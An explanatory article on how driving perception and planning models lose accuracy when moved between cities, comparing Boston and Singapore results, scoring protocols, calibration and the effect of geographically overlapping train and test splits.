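# Driving perception models transferred across cities, climates and road conventions

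## What changes for a driving perception model when it moves to a new place?

A driving perception model is a learned program that turns readings from a vehicle's cameras, radar and lidar into a description of the road around it. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Developers train the model on recordings from particular streets, in a place called the source city. The vehicle may then be used in a different place, called the target city, where the model often makes more mistakes because the light, the cars, the road markings, the wildlife or the side of the road that traffic drives on differ. Zero-shot transfer means using the model in the target city without training it on any data from there.

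### What the model produces and how it learns

Perception models have three common outputs. A 3D detector puts a box around each vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes each box with seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading. A segmentation model gives every pixel of an image a class, such as road, building or car. Other models draw a map of the road as seen from above, with lanes, crossings and drivable surface.

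Driving perception models all learn from recorded drives in which people have labelled the right answers. Training adjusts a model's parameters until its output comes close to those labels. Labelling is slow, which is the main reason nobody labels every new city from scratch. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) reports that finely labelling and checking one street image took more than an hour and a half on average.

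In most automated vehicles, the perception model's output goes to a prediction stage, which estimates where other road users will move, and then to a planner, which chooses a path. End-to-end driving models combine these stages in one network that turns sensor data into a planned path. In both designs, perception errors carry over into prediction and planning. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, added realistic noise to the position and size of the objects that a learned planner received, and its driving score in simulation fell from 0.67 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop is small, but the noise only shifted and resized objects, so the result doesn't cover cases where the detector misses a pedestrian altogether.

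Much of the evidence on transfer comes from a handful of public datasets. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) lists KITTI's location and size alongside its own, and *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a selection of difficult moments from the nuPlan recordings.

| Dataset | Recorded in | Size | Labels | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | 1.5 hours | 3D boxes, front view only | No night, no rain |
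| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly in Germany | 5,000 finely and 20,000 coarsely labelled images | Pixel classes | Spring to autumn, no heavy rain or snow |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds | 3D boxes, road map | Day and night, some rain |
| Waymo Open Dataset | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds | 3D boxes, image boxes | Day, night and dawn |
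| nuPlan | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | 1,282 hours, 128 of them with sensor data | Software-made object tracks and signal states, road map | No night, no heavy rain |
| NAVSIM | Same recordings as nuPlan | 103,000 training and 12,000 test samples | Same as nuPlan | Same as nuPlan |

The public datasets are small by current standards. *STELLAR* (2026) describes training 3D detectors of up to 500 million parameters on more than 50 million driving examples, while nuScenes has 28,130 training samples. A performance drop measured on the public datasets may differ in size for a model trained on a thousand times more data.

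### What differs between places

The most obvious difference is appearance, which includes light, weather, vegetation and building materials. In an early check on how much it matters, Cordts and colleagues trained a segmentation network on 500 Cityscapes images and tested it on subsets of images from other cities. Splitting the test images by east and west, north and south, or large and small city changed the score by less than 1.5 points. Images from cold days, which tend to be cloudy, scored 4.5 points above the average, and images from warm, sunny days scored 0.9 points below it. Within Germany and its neighbours, then, the softness of the light affected the score more than the city did. These results can't be extended to a move to another continent.

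The objects change too. *Multimodal 3D Object Detection on Unseen Domains* (Hegde, Lohit and colleagues) lists the typical car box as 3.90 metres long and 1.60 wide in KITTI, and 4.70 by 2.10 in the Waymo Open Dataset. A detector trained on American cars will tend to draw its boxes too large in Karlsruhe, where KITTI was recorded. Some places also have vehicle types and animals that never appeared in the training drives.

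Road layout and rules form another group of changes, which includes signs, signals, lane markings, local habits and driving side (whether traffic keeps left or right). Karnchanachari and colleagues mention Pittsburgh's well-known, seemingly unofficial order of precedence for left turns. Driving side appears to explain only part of the difference between cities such as Boston and Singapore. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) mirrored the Singapore map so that a driving policy trained in Boston would encounter traffic on the side it was used to. The gains were small compared with those from further training in simulation.

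The last difference is in the sensors. An operator that ships its own cars to a new city can keep the same sensors, but researchers who compare datasets cannot. Yang, Shi and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material for ST3D* that a Waymo scene has about 160,000 lidar points and a nuScenes scene about 25,000.

Developers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, which lists the roads, area, weather, speeds and times of day in which the vehicle is meant to operate. A made-up example would be the mapped streets of one district, below 50 km/h, in daylight, without heavy rain. Moving to a new city always changes the area, and may unintentionally change other conditions, since the new city can have more rain or earlier winter dusk. The training data may not cover everything in the domain. For instance, a model trained only on nuPlan would have no night driving in its training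 data, even if its domain included night.

### The scores

Intersection over union, or IoU, measures how well a predicted region fits the true one: the overlap divided by the combined extent. For pixels, Cordts and colleagues write it as

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels correctly given a class, FP those wrongly given it and FN those missed. Suppose a model marks 100 pixels as road, 80 of them rightly, and misses 20 more. Its IoU is 80 / (80 + 20 + 20), or 0.67. The same idea works for boxes. Take a car 4 metres long and 2 wide, seen from above, and a predicted box of the right size that sits 1 metre too far forward. The overlap is 6 square metres, the combined extent 10, and the IoU 0.6.

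Mean average precision (mAP) scores a detector on both missed objects and false alarms. Precision is the share of its boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. On a street with two cars, a detector might return three boxes. The most confident box is right, the next is a false alarm, and the least confident is right. Accepting only the first box finds half the cars with a precision of 1. Finding both cars requires accepting all three boxes, which lowers precision to 2/3. Averaging over recall gives (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83, or 83 points. If pedestrians score 47 on the same test, the mAP over the two classes is 65.

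Benchmarks differ in which boxes they count as correct. KITTI requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars, so the box in the example above, which is off by a metre, would count as a false alarm and the car as missed. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues instead match boxes by the distance between their centres, because a pedestrian's box is so small that a slight shift can bring its IoU to zero. They average the results over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. mAP scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable.

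The oldest score for planned paths is L2 error, the distance in metres between the planned path and the one the human driver took. A plan that is 0.5 metres from the human's position after one second, 1.0 after two and 1.5 after three has an average L2 error of 1.0 metre. L2 error is a weak score. It penalises safe paths that differ from the human's, and *NAVSIM* notes that about three quarters of nuScenes scenarios are simple straight driving, in which a network with no camera input reached leading L2 results.

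Collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit another road user. These rates can be based on very few collisions. *RoCA* (2025), a method for cross-city driving, lowered one model's rate from 0.114% to 0.096% when the model was transferred from Boston to Singapore. On a test set as large as the full nuScenes validation set, which has 6,019 frames, that difference would be about one frame.

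The NAVSIM benchmark replaces both with a driving score from 0 to 100, PDMS (Predictive Driver Model Score). For each scene its software simulates the planned path over four seconds and computes

PDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

NC is 1 if the car has no at-fault collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it leaves. The bracket combines progress along the route (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C), each between 0 and 1. A plan with no collision, 0.8 for progress and full marks for the rest scores 100 × (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 92. The same plan would score about 46 if the car hit a traffic cone and 0 if it left the road.

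Human drivers score 95 on the benchmark's test scenes, and a car that only holds its speed and heading scores 22. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 94.6 for a camera-only model, which leaves little room for improvement. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the other road users replay their recorded motion and never react to the car, so matching the human score is weaker evidence of good driving than it may seem.

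### How a transfer experiment works

A sound transfer experiment needs two models and one set of test scenes. Researchers train one model on the source city only. They train a reference model, often under the name "oracle", with labelled data from the target city. Then they run both on the same target scenes, and the difference is the transfer gap:

transfer gap = score of the reference model − score of the source-only model.

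For L2 error and collision rate, where lower is better, the subtraction runs the other way. A remedy, such as domain adaptation (changing a trained model so that it works better on target-city data, with or without labels), closes some share of this gap:

share closed = (adapted score − source-only score) / (reference score − source-only score) × 100%.

*ST3D* (2021) moved a lidar car detector from the Waymo Open Dataset to KITTI and retrained it there on its own more reliable predictions. The detector scored 27.48 when trained only on Waymo and 61.83 after adaptation, compared with 73.45 for the reference model. Adaptation therefore closed 34.35 points of the 45.97-point gap, or 74.7%. *Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (2025) still calculates the share of the gap closed in the same way.

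Both numbers depend on choices unrelated to the cities. *ST3D* used a strict IoU limit of 0.7. When Yang and colleagues relaxed it to 0.5, the source-only detector scored 89.94 and the reference 92.28, narrowing the gap from 46 points to just over 2. The source-only detector had been finding the German cars, but its boxes did not fit them tightly enough to meet the 0.7 limit.

The share of the gap closed also depends on how strong the reference model is. Yang and colleagues raised their reference model's score to 81.87 with a finer grid and an extra training technique. Against that score, the adapted model's 61.83 closes 63% of the gap instead of 75%, though the adapted model might have gained from the same changes. An adapted model can also outperform its reference. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Monocular 3D Object Detection via Self-Training* (2022) reports closing around 110% of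 the gap between nuScenes and KITTI for a camera-only detector.

Some studies have no reference model trained in the target city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares a Boston-trained model's results in Singapore with its results in Boston. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner in Las Vegas and tested it in simulation with reactive traffic, where it scored 0.57 in Las Vegas and 0.18 in Singapore. Such a drop combines the effects of the target city's unfamiliarity and its difficulty. If Singapore's streets are harder for every planner, one trained there would score lower too, and testing such a reference model is the only way to measure how much lower.

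### What else changes along with the place

Even with a reference model, the two models may differ in more than geography, and a common difference is the amount of training data. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained on the 12,435 Singapore samples of nuScenes with one trained on all 28,130 samples from both cities, and tests both in Boston. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but the Singapore model had fewer than half as many distinct samples to learn from, and some of its deficit would probably appear even if all 28,130 samples came from Singapore. Data volume may also explain why transfer between two datasets can work much better in one direction than the other. In *OV3D-Bench* (2026), a camera-based detector trained on nuScenes reached 75% of the score of a KITTI-trained one on KITTI, while the KITTI-trained detector reached only 35% of the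 nuScenes-trained one's score on nuScenes. KITTI is smaller than nuScenes and covers only one city.

Differences in sensors and labelling rules can lower a model's score more than the new place itself does. Lu, Khatounabadi and Radha (2026), in *MUSDA*, moved a detector that combines cameras and lidar from nuScenes to the Waymo Open Dataset, where it scored 25.8 for cars. Aligning the ground height in the two datasets raised the score to 34.2. Leaving out the strength of lidar reflections, which varies between sensors, raised it to 44.0, and dropping speed prediction raised it to 50.6. Merging the two lists of object classes then raised it to 61.0. A model trained on Waymo labels scored 78.8, so these four steps closed about two thirds of the gap without any adaptation to the streets. For pedestrians, merging the classes produced nearly all of the gain, raising the score from 17.9 to 55.5.

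A labelling rule can also make a correct detection count as wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the Lyft dataset, recorded in the United States, leaves many objects at the sides of the road unlabelled. If a detector trained on Waymo data finds one of these unlabelled cars, the detection counts as a false positive.

Comparisons within one dataset avoid most differences in sensors and labelling. The nuScenes team drove two cars of the same model with identical sensor layouts in Boston and Singapore and labelled both cities under one scheme, which makes that pair the cleanest public test of a change of city. The effect of the city still can't be separated from that of the driving side, because Singapore is the only place in nuScenes with left-hand traffic. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) notes the same problem in nuPlan. It trains a model on three of the four nuPlan cities and tests it on the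 fourth. When the fourth is Singapore, both the city and left-hand traffic are new to the model.

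## How much is lost between Boston and Singapore?

Driving models trained in one of the two nuScenes cities do clearly worse in the other. In the test that covers the most tasks, scores for detecting objects and mapping the street fell by about two fifths, and the error in planned paths rose by a fifth. The share of this loss caused by the change of city is less certain, because most of the experiments lack a fair reference model and some of their results come from only a handful of frames.

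### Two cities in one dataset

*xMUDA* (2019), a method for adapting segmentation models, split nuScenes into a Boston part and a Singapore part to test transfer in the same year the dataset appeared. *Cross-modal Learning for Domain Adaptation in 3D Semantic Segmentation* (2021) later used this split alongside four other transfers, which went from simulated to real data, from one set of sensors to another, from day to night, and from sunny cities to a rainy one. The transfer from the United States to Singapore was the one meant to test changes in street layout and driving side, and it kept the sensors the same. *UniD-Shift* (2026) still uses this transfer.

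Standard nuScenes scores don't measure transfer between Boston and Singapore, because the training and validation sets each include both cities. Boston supplies 15,695 of the training frames (55.8%) and Singapore the rest. *LiOn-XA* (2024) uses 2,929 Singapore frames for testing, which leaves 3,090 Boston frames in the validation set of 6,019.

A test on a new dataset can also include cities from the training data. *SV-WAM* (2026) trains a planner on NAVSIM and runs it on nuScenes without adaptation, but both datasets include recordings from Boston and Singapore, so neither city is new to the planner.

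Conditions may also differ between the cities, even though the sensors are the same. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) counts 99 night scenes and 165 rain scenes among the 850 scenes in the training and validation sets. If one city has more of these scenes than the other, some of the drop in performance between the cities comes from darkness or rain.

Early results came from segmentation. *UniDA3D* (2022) trained a camera network and a lidar network in the United States and tested both in Singapore, where they reached a mean IoU of 58.8 and 63.2. After further training that included labels for 5% of the Singapore frames, the camera network rose to 67.8 and the lidar network fell to 61.5. The new city seems to have hurt the camera network more, which would make sense if much of the difference lies in how the streets look. However, these tests use only a few broad classes. *xMUDA*,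 for example, merges cars, trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles into one class, so confusing a Singapore bus with a truck does not lower the score.

### Losses in perception and planning

Qian and colleagues built CityTransfer-Bench to measure the loss across several tasks. They train models on all the Singapore scenes, which come from One-North, Queenstown and Holland Village, and test them on all the Boston scenes, which come from the Seaport area. They use three existing camera-based models. StreamPETR detects objects in 3D, Cross-View Transformer draws a map of the street from above, and UniAD plans a path. They compare each Singapore-trained model with a reference version trained on both cities.

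| Task | Score | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore only | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | mAP | 16.45 | 10.18 | −38% |
| Detection | NDS | 34.82 | 28.05 | −19% |
| Street map | Mean IoU | 76.01 | 43.47 | −43% |
| Planning | L2 error | 0.871 m | 1.045 m | +20% |
| Planning | Collision rate | 0.373% | 0.442% | +18% |

Half of NDS, the nuScenes detection score, is mAP. The other half measures how accurately the matched boxes give an object's position, size, heading, speed and attributes, such as whether a car is parked. The table implies that this second half fell from about 53 to 46 points, or 14%. Most of the loss in detection performance therefore came from missed objects and false alarms, and the matched boxes were only somewhat less accurate. Wrong box sizes, the main fault in the transfer from Waymo to KITTI, don't lower mAP on nuScenes.

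The loss was largest for the map. It was nearly the same under a stricter threshold (41.97 against 75.31), so it doesn't depend on where the benchmark sets the cut-off.

Planning got worse by a smaller proportion than mAP or IoU, probably because a planner can handle the mostly straight driving in nuScenes without an accurate map of the street. Errors are larger on turns, which depend more on perception. In *RoCA*, an end-to-end model trained only in Boston, VAD-T, had an average L2 error in Singapore of 1.245 metres overall and 1.629 metres in scenes where the car had to turn.

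The percentages also make planning look a little better than it should, because they compare a fall in a score with a rise in an error, which are different quantities. Detection's shortfall from a perfect score of 100 rose from 83.55 to 89.82 points, an increase of less than 8%. The street map's shortfall more than doubled, from 24 to 57 points, so it still looks far worse than planning by this measure.

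The collision rates deserve little weight. The difference between 0.442% and 0.373% is about 13 frames if the test covers every labelled Boston frame, and about two if it covers only the validation frames. Other results from the same benchmark suggest that the difference is noise. CityGen, the image generator that Qian and colleagues propose as a remedy, lowered the Singapore model's collision rate to 0.350%, below the reference model's, even though the Singapore model's detection and map scores stayed well below the reference. The collision rate fell again, to 0.333%, when half of the real training data was removed.

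### Is the reference model a fair one?

Experiments with reduced data give a rough idea of how much the reference model in CityTransfer-Bench benefits from its larger training set. When Qian and colleagues halved the real Singapore data for a model that had also trained on generated images, mAP fell from 13.06 to 12.49 and mean IoU from 50.84 to 48.78, about 4% each. Those losses are much smaller than the 38% and 43% in the table. Unless the generated images reduced the effect of the cut, the amount of data explains little of the perception gap.

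For planning, however, halving the data raised the L2 error from 0.984 to 1.116 metres. That increase of 0.132 metres is about three quarters of the benchmark's 0.174-metre planning gap. On this evidence, a planner trained on twice as much Singapore data might have done nearly as well in Boston as the reference did.

A more serious doubt is that the reference model may have been tested on scenes it was trained on. Qian and colleagues say that it was trained on the full nuScenes dataset and that the test covers all Boston scenes. If both statements are literally true, the model had already trained on 15,695 of the 18,785 labelled Boston frames in the test, or 84% of them. Its scores would then partly reflect memorization, and the gap would look larger than it is. The benchmark's description also calls the Boston scenes held out, which is true for the Singapore model but may not be for the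 reference model.

In either case, the reference model's mAP of 16.45 is surprisingly low for a camera detector trained on both cities. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports 38.25 on the standard mixed test for PETR, an older detector of the same family. Boston could be a harder test than the mixture, but a model that had seen most of the test frames should have scored higher. Something else in the training or scoring probably lowered the detector's score, and a stronger detector might lose a different share of its score between cities.

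The buildings, the road layout and the driving side all change together between Boston and Singapore, so even a perfect reference model would not show which of them causes the loss. CityGen partly separates these factors by giving scenes with Singapore layouts the look of Boston. Training on its images recovered 46% of the detection loss but only 23% of the street-map loss. This could be because the map model performs poorly on unfamiliar layouts as well as unfamiliar surfaces, but imperfect images could produce the same pattern.

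### Planned paths in both directions

*RoCA* measured the transfer in both directions with two end-to-end driving models, SparseDrive-S and VAD-T, which plan from camera images. Only SparseDrive-S also receives the car's own motion as an input. The first row for each model below comes from training on both cities and testing on the mixed validation set. The other rows show results without any adaptation to the target city.

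| Model | Trained in | Tested in | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-T | Both | Both | 0.91 m | 0.39% |
| VAD-T | Boston | Singapore | 1.245 m | 0.430% |
| VAD-T | Singapore | Boston | 1.157 m | 0.224% |
| SparseDrive-S | Both | Both | 0.65 m | 0.14% |
| SparseDrive-S | Boston | Singapore | 0.904 m | 0.174% |
| SparseDrive-S | Singapore | Boston | 1.014 m | 0.241% |

The L2 error was 27% to 56% higher after the change of city than with joint training and testing on both cities. These figures don't strictly measure the transfer gap, because the mixed test set contains different scenes from either single-city test. VAD-T, for example, collided less often in Boston, which it had not been trained on, than the jointly trained version did across both cities, presumably because the Boston scenes offer fewer chances to collide.

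A fairer comparison tests both models on the same Singapore scenes. After *RoCA* fine-tuned SparseDrive-S with Singapore labels, its error there fell by 0.36 metres, or 40%, to 0.544 metres. The same fine-tuning reduced VAD-T's error by only 0.05 metres. Either VAD-T had little to gain from Singapore data or, more likely, the fine-tuning worked badly for it.

It isn't clear which direction is harder, because VAD-T did worse in Singapore and SparseDrive-S did worse in Boston. The Boston figures are also in doubt. *RoCA* prints identical values for all Boston scenes and for the subset in which the car turns. The two sets should give different errors, so one column was probably copied into the other by mistake. If the values belong to the turning scenes, the table above overstates the errors in Boston.

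The scoring protocol can change the result as much as the city does. When *RoCA* scored the same transfers under VAD's protocol, VAD-T's error in Singapore dropped from 1.245 to 0.78 metres, and Boston, at 0.86 metres, replaced Singapore as the harder city.

Protocols often differ in how they average errors over time. Suppose a plan drifts a further 0.25 metres from the human's path every half second. Some protocols average the errors at one, two and three seconds, which gives 1.0 metre. Others take the mean of all the errors up to each of those times, giving 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 metres, and then average these to get 0.625, more than a third lower for the same plan. Protocols also differ in how they treat invalid frames and how finely they divide the road when checking for collisions. An L2 error of 0.9 metres in one paper and 1.2 in another is therefore no evidence that the second model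 transfers worse.

### Differences within Singapore

A citywide average can hide large differences between districts. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* trained SparseDrive only on Boston data and reported results separately for the three Singapore districts.

| Tested in | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |
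| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |

The L2 error was between 1.7 and 2.2 times as high in Singapore as in Boston. Within Singapore, it was 0.26 metres higher in Holland Village than in One-North, which is more than half the difference between One-North and Boston. An operator who tested only in One-North would have underestimated the error in Holland Village by a fifth.

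The two scores also rank the districts differently. One-North and Queenstown had almost the same L2 error, but One-North's collision rate was more than four times Queenstown's. A path that strays a metre from the human driver's may be harmless on an empty road but cause a collision on a crowded one. In scenes with strong interaction between road users, which made up less than 5% of the Singapore test data, the model's L2 error was only 0.84 metres, lower than in any district, but its collision rate was 1.15%, more than double the worst district's.

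Again, the collision rates are based on few events. If the test used the 3,090 Boston validation frames, one colliding frame at one of the three time horizons would produce the 0.01%. Singapore has fewer than 1,000 validation frames per district on average, so 0.51% would be about five frames and 0.10% about one. These counts are too small to show that the model is 51 times as dangerous in Holland Village as in Boston. There are even fewer strong-interaction scenes, and their results look erratic. Adding artificial fog to the images, which is unlikely to make the model drive more safely, lowered the collision rate from 1.15% to 0.51%, and making the images brighter lowered it to 0.19%.

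Without a Singapore-trained reference model, the district test can't show how much of the rise in L2 error comes from harder streets. Results on nuPlan suggest that harder streets could account for a large part of it. *To Route or to Adapt?* fine-tuned a planner with one city left out at a time and measured the largest sideways deviation of its paths. In Singapore the deviation averaged 5.93 metres when Singapore was left out and 5.40 metres when it was included. In Boston it was about 2 metres or less in both cases. Most of the difference between the two cities therefore remained even when the planner was fine-tuned on Singapore data.

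That comparison is also limited, because the test used 50 scenes per city and the spread between scenes was larger than the averages. Only about 9,000 of the 67,000 scenes came from Singapore, so the planner may never have learned the city well. *RoCA*'s fine-tuned SparseDrive-S had 40% lower error on the same scenes, which suggests that local data has a larger effect. Both results are consistent with Singapore being both harder to drive in and unfamiliar.

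Narrow roads seem to cause some of the difficulty. When *UniDA3D* picked the American frames most useful for adapting to Singapore, it tended to choose narrow streets. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* shows a Boston-trained driving policy failing in a narrow Singapore lane. In another simulated scene, two cars under such a policy drift to the right, towards the side they would use in Boston, and collide head-on after 3.3 seconds.

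### Are the detector's confidence scores still reliable?

A detector assigns each box a confidence between 0 and 1, and the rest of the driving system uses that confidence to decide which boxes to act on. The confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the boxes with a confidence near 0.8 are correct. A detector that makes more mistakes in a new city would be less dangerous if its confidence fell to match.

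Beemelmanns and colleagues tested this on PETR. They sorted its boxes into 25 bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of boxes that were right:

calibration error = Σ (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |average confidence − precision|.

If all the boxes fell into one bin with an average confidence of 0.80 and a precision of 0.65, the error would be 15 points.

The usual remedy is to correct the detector's confidences without retraining the detector, using a separate set of labelled scenes. Temperature scaling divides the detector's raw scores by a fixed number, Platt scaling also shifts them, and isotonic regression fits a rising, step-shaped curve from confidence to precision. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted each correction separately for every object class. In one experiment, the training, correction and test scenes came from both cities. In the other,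 the training and correction scenes came only from Boston and the test scenes from Singapore.

| Correction | Calibration error, both cities | Calibration error, Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Platt scaling | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Isotonic regression with density | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The raw confidences became only a little less reliable in Singapore, but the corrections lost more of their effectiveness. Isotonic regression removed 65% of the calibration error when the cities were mixed and 49% when it was fitted in Boston and applied in Singapore. A correction fitted in the source city is still better than none, but its score there overstates how well it will work elsewhere.

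The last row shows the method Beemelmanns and colleagues propose. PETR represents each candidate object as a list of 256 numbers. The method first learns which lists are typical of correctly detected objects in the training data. For a new object, it calculates a density, which measures how typical the object's list is, and combines it with the detector's confidence before applying the isotonic curve. Two boxes with the same original confidence can therefore get different final confidences if one object's list is more typical than the other's. The method reduced the error in Singapore to 3.6 points, close to the level for mixed cities, without using any Singapore labels.

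PETR also estimates the uncertainty in each box's position, and these estimates are much worse. A well-calibrated 90% range should contain the true position 90% of the time. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the average difference between the stated and actual percentages across all such ranges. With temperature scaling, it was 1.7 points for mixed cities and 8.6 from Boston to Singapore. Taking density into account reduced the latter only to 8.4. They describe geometric features as relatively invariant across locations and their method's performance as robust, which is hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase. The same correction did better on artificially corrupted images, with an average difference of 3.8 points.

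Some of that deterioration may come from the smaller training set, since the Boston detector had just over half of the data, and no Singapore-trained detector is available for comparison. Whatever the cause, it affects any system that tracks objects from frame to frame, because the system uses the detector's stated uncertainty to weight each new position, and in Singapore that uncertainty is wrong. Recalibration also can't help when the detector misses a pedestrian completely, because there is no box with a confidence score to correct.

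## Do standard test scores reward remembering the streets?

Standard test scores largely do reward remembering the streets. Public driving datasets cover small areas, and the recording cars passed the same streets many times. If one drive along a street is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model can learn the street's appearance and lane layout in training and use them in the test. It can't do this in a new city, so its home score is higher than it would be on unfamiliar streets. A developer who relies on that score will underestimate how much performance drops when the model is moved. The effect is largest for models that draw maps. It is smaller for path planning, where researchers still disagree about how much it matters.

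### Maps drawn from memory

Researchers first noticed the problem in online mapping, which means drawing lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from its current sensor readings, without a stored map. Most researchers test these models on nuScenes or on Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities. The standard splits of both datasets separate training scenes from test scenes by time, not by place.

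Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *StreamMapNet* that 85% of the area in the nuScenes validation set also appears in the training set, counting all ground within 30 metres of the car. They argue that this matters little for detecting objects, because different cars are on the street each time. But the road stays the same, so a mapping model can score well by memorising the map of each place.

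Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) found in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* that 79.4% of validation frames and 85.5% of test frames in nuScenes lie within 5 metres of a training frame. They then made a geographic split, which keeps the test scenes away from places in the training data, and retrained existing models on it. The mAP of MapTRv2, a camera-based model, fell from 61.5 to 26.7 on the validation set and from 72.7 to 26.2 on the test set. For maps, mAP counts a predicted line as correct if its average distance from the true line is below a limit, and averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres.

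Harder test streets could also lower the score, but two other observations suggest that the models remembered streets. An older model, MapTR, correctly drew a road edge hidden from every camera and a lane divider behind trucks and barriers, although it used images from a single moment. After training on the geographic split, it could no longer do this. Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. Its validation score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split and by no more than 0.7 on the geographic one, where the streets were unfamiliar. The extra frames showed the training streets from more positions, which made those streets easier to recognise.

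Mapping models have improved a great deal since then. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds satellite images to the camera input and compares its model with MapTracker, a strong camera-only model.

| Model | Input | mAP, original split | mAP, geographic split | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2 | Cameras | 61.5 | 26.7 | 57% |
| MapTracker | Cameras | 76.1 | 40.3 | 47% |
| ReSMap | Cameras and satellite images | 84.9 | 54.9 | 35% |

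The MapTRv2 result uses the geographic split of Lilja and colleagues, and the other two use the split that Yuan and colleagues adopted, so small differences between the rows mean little. The best score on unfamiliar streets has doubled but is still below what MapTRv2 reached on familiar ones. ReSMap has the smallest relative loss, probably because a satellite image shows the layout of an unfamiliar street as clearly as that of a familiar one. Some researchers now use a geographic split by default, as *MapLightning* (2026) does.

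### Familiar places and familiar road shapes

Neighbouring streets often have similar layouts, so a geographic split tests a model on less familiar road shapes as well as new places. To separate these effects, Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, calculated each validation scene's distance to the nearest training scene and how much its map differed from the most similar training map. They then compared scenes close to a training scene with scenes farther away whose road shapes were equally familiar.

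On nuScenes, MapTRv2's median error in the shape of the predicted lines was 25% higher at places absent from its training data than at places included in it. For three other models, the increase ranged from 24% to 57%. On Argoverse 2, the increase was between 7% and 22%. The road shapes in both groups of places were equally similar to those in the training data, so these increases are good evidence that the models memorize particular places.

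Among scenes far from any training scene, error also rose as the road layout became less familiar. Across all nuScenes validation scenes, MapTRv2's error correlated more strongly with layout unfamiliarity (0.57) than with distance from the training data (0.38). Some of the fall from 61.5 to 26.7 therefore comes from a narrow range of road shapes in training. Separating the two causes helps more with choosing a remedy than with predicting how a model will perform in a new city. The model has not seen the new city's streets, and their layouts are often unfamiliar too, so the lower score is the better guide in either case.

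### What happens to planned paths?

NAVSIM scores only the path a model plans, and a planner could in principle drive well without remembering any streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examined whether planners do remember them. It found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Its geographic split lowers this to 0.2% while keeping all four cities in the training, validation and test sets.

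Scoring each model on the test set of its own split would have hidden most of the effect. Scored that way, Latent TransFuser (LTF), a camera-only planner, lost 0.3 points and a planner without sensors gained 2.3, because the two test sets contain different scenes. Poh and colleagues therefore scored both versions of each model on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The version trained on the original split had often trained on another drive along the same street, while the version trained on the geographic split never had.

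| Model | Input | PDMS, original split | PDMS, geographic split | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | Cameras | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | The car's own motion | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

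Ego-MLP can't recognise a place, because it receives only the car's present state and past path. Its loss of 1.5 points roughly shows how much changing the training data matters without visual memory. The three models with sensors all lost more.

The last two columns are the strongest evidence. They separate the 6,769 scenes where a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction from the 1,172 where none had. In the second group, DiffusionDrive and DrivoR lost almost nothing when trained on the geographic split, and LTF improved. If the geographic split simply produced worse planners, they would have done worse in both groups. Poh and colleagues attribute LTF's improvement to about ten drives in Singapore, which has a larger share of the geographic training set, but a direct test of this explanation was inconclusive.

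DiffusionDrive and LTF each had three training runs per split, and the loss in score appeared in every pairing of the runs. DrivoR had only one run per split, so the exact size of its loss is less certain.

Most of the 3-to-6-point loss comes from scenes in which the plan fails completely. On unfamiliar streets, the share of scenes with a score of zero was about twice as high as with the original training split, rising from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. In the remaining scenes, the average score fell by at most 1.4 points.

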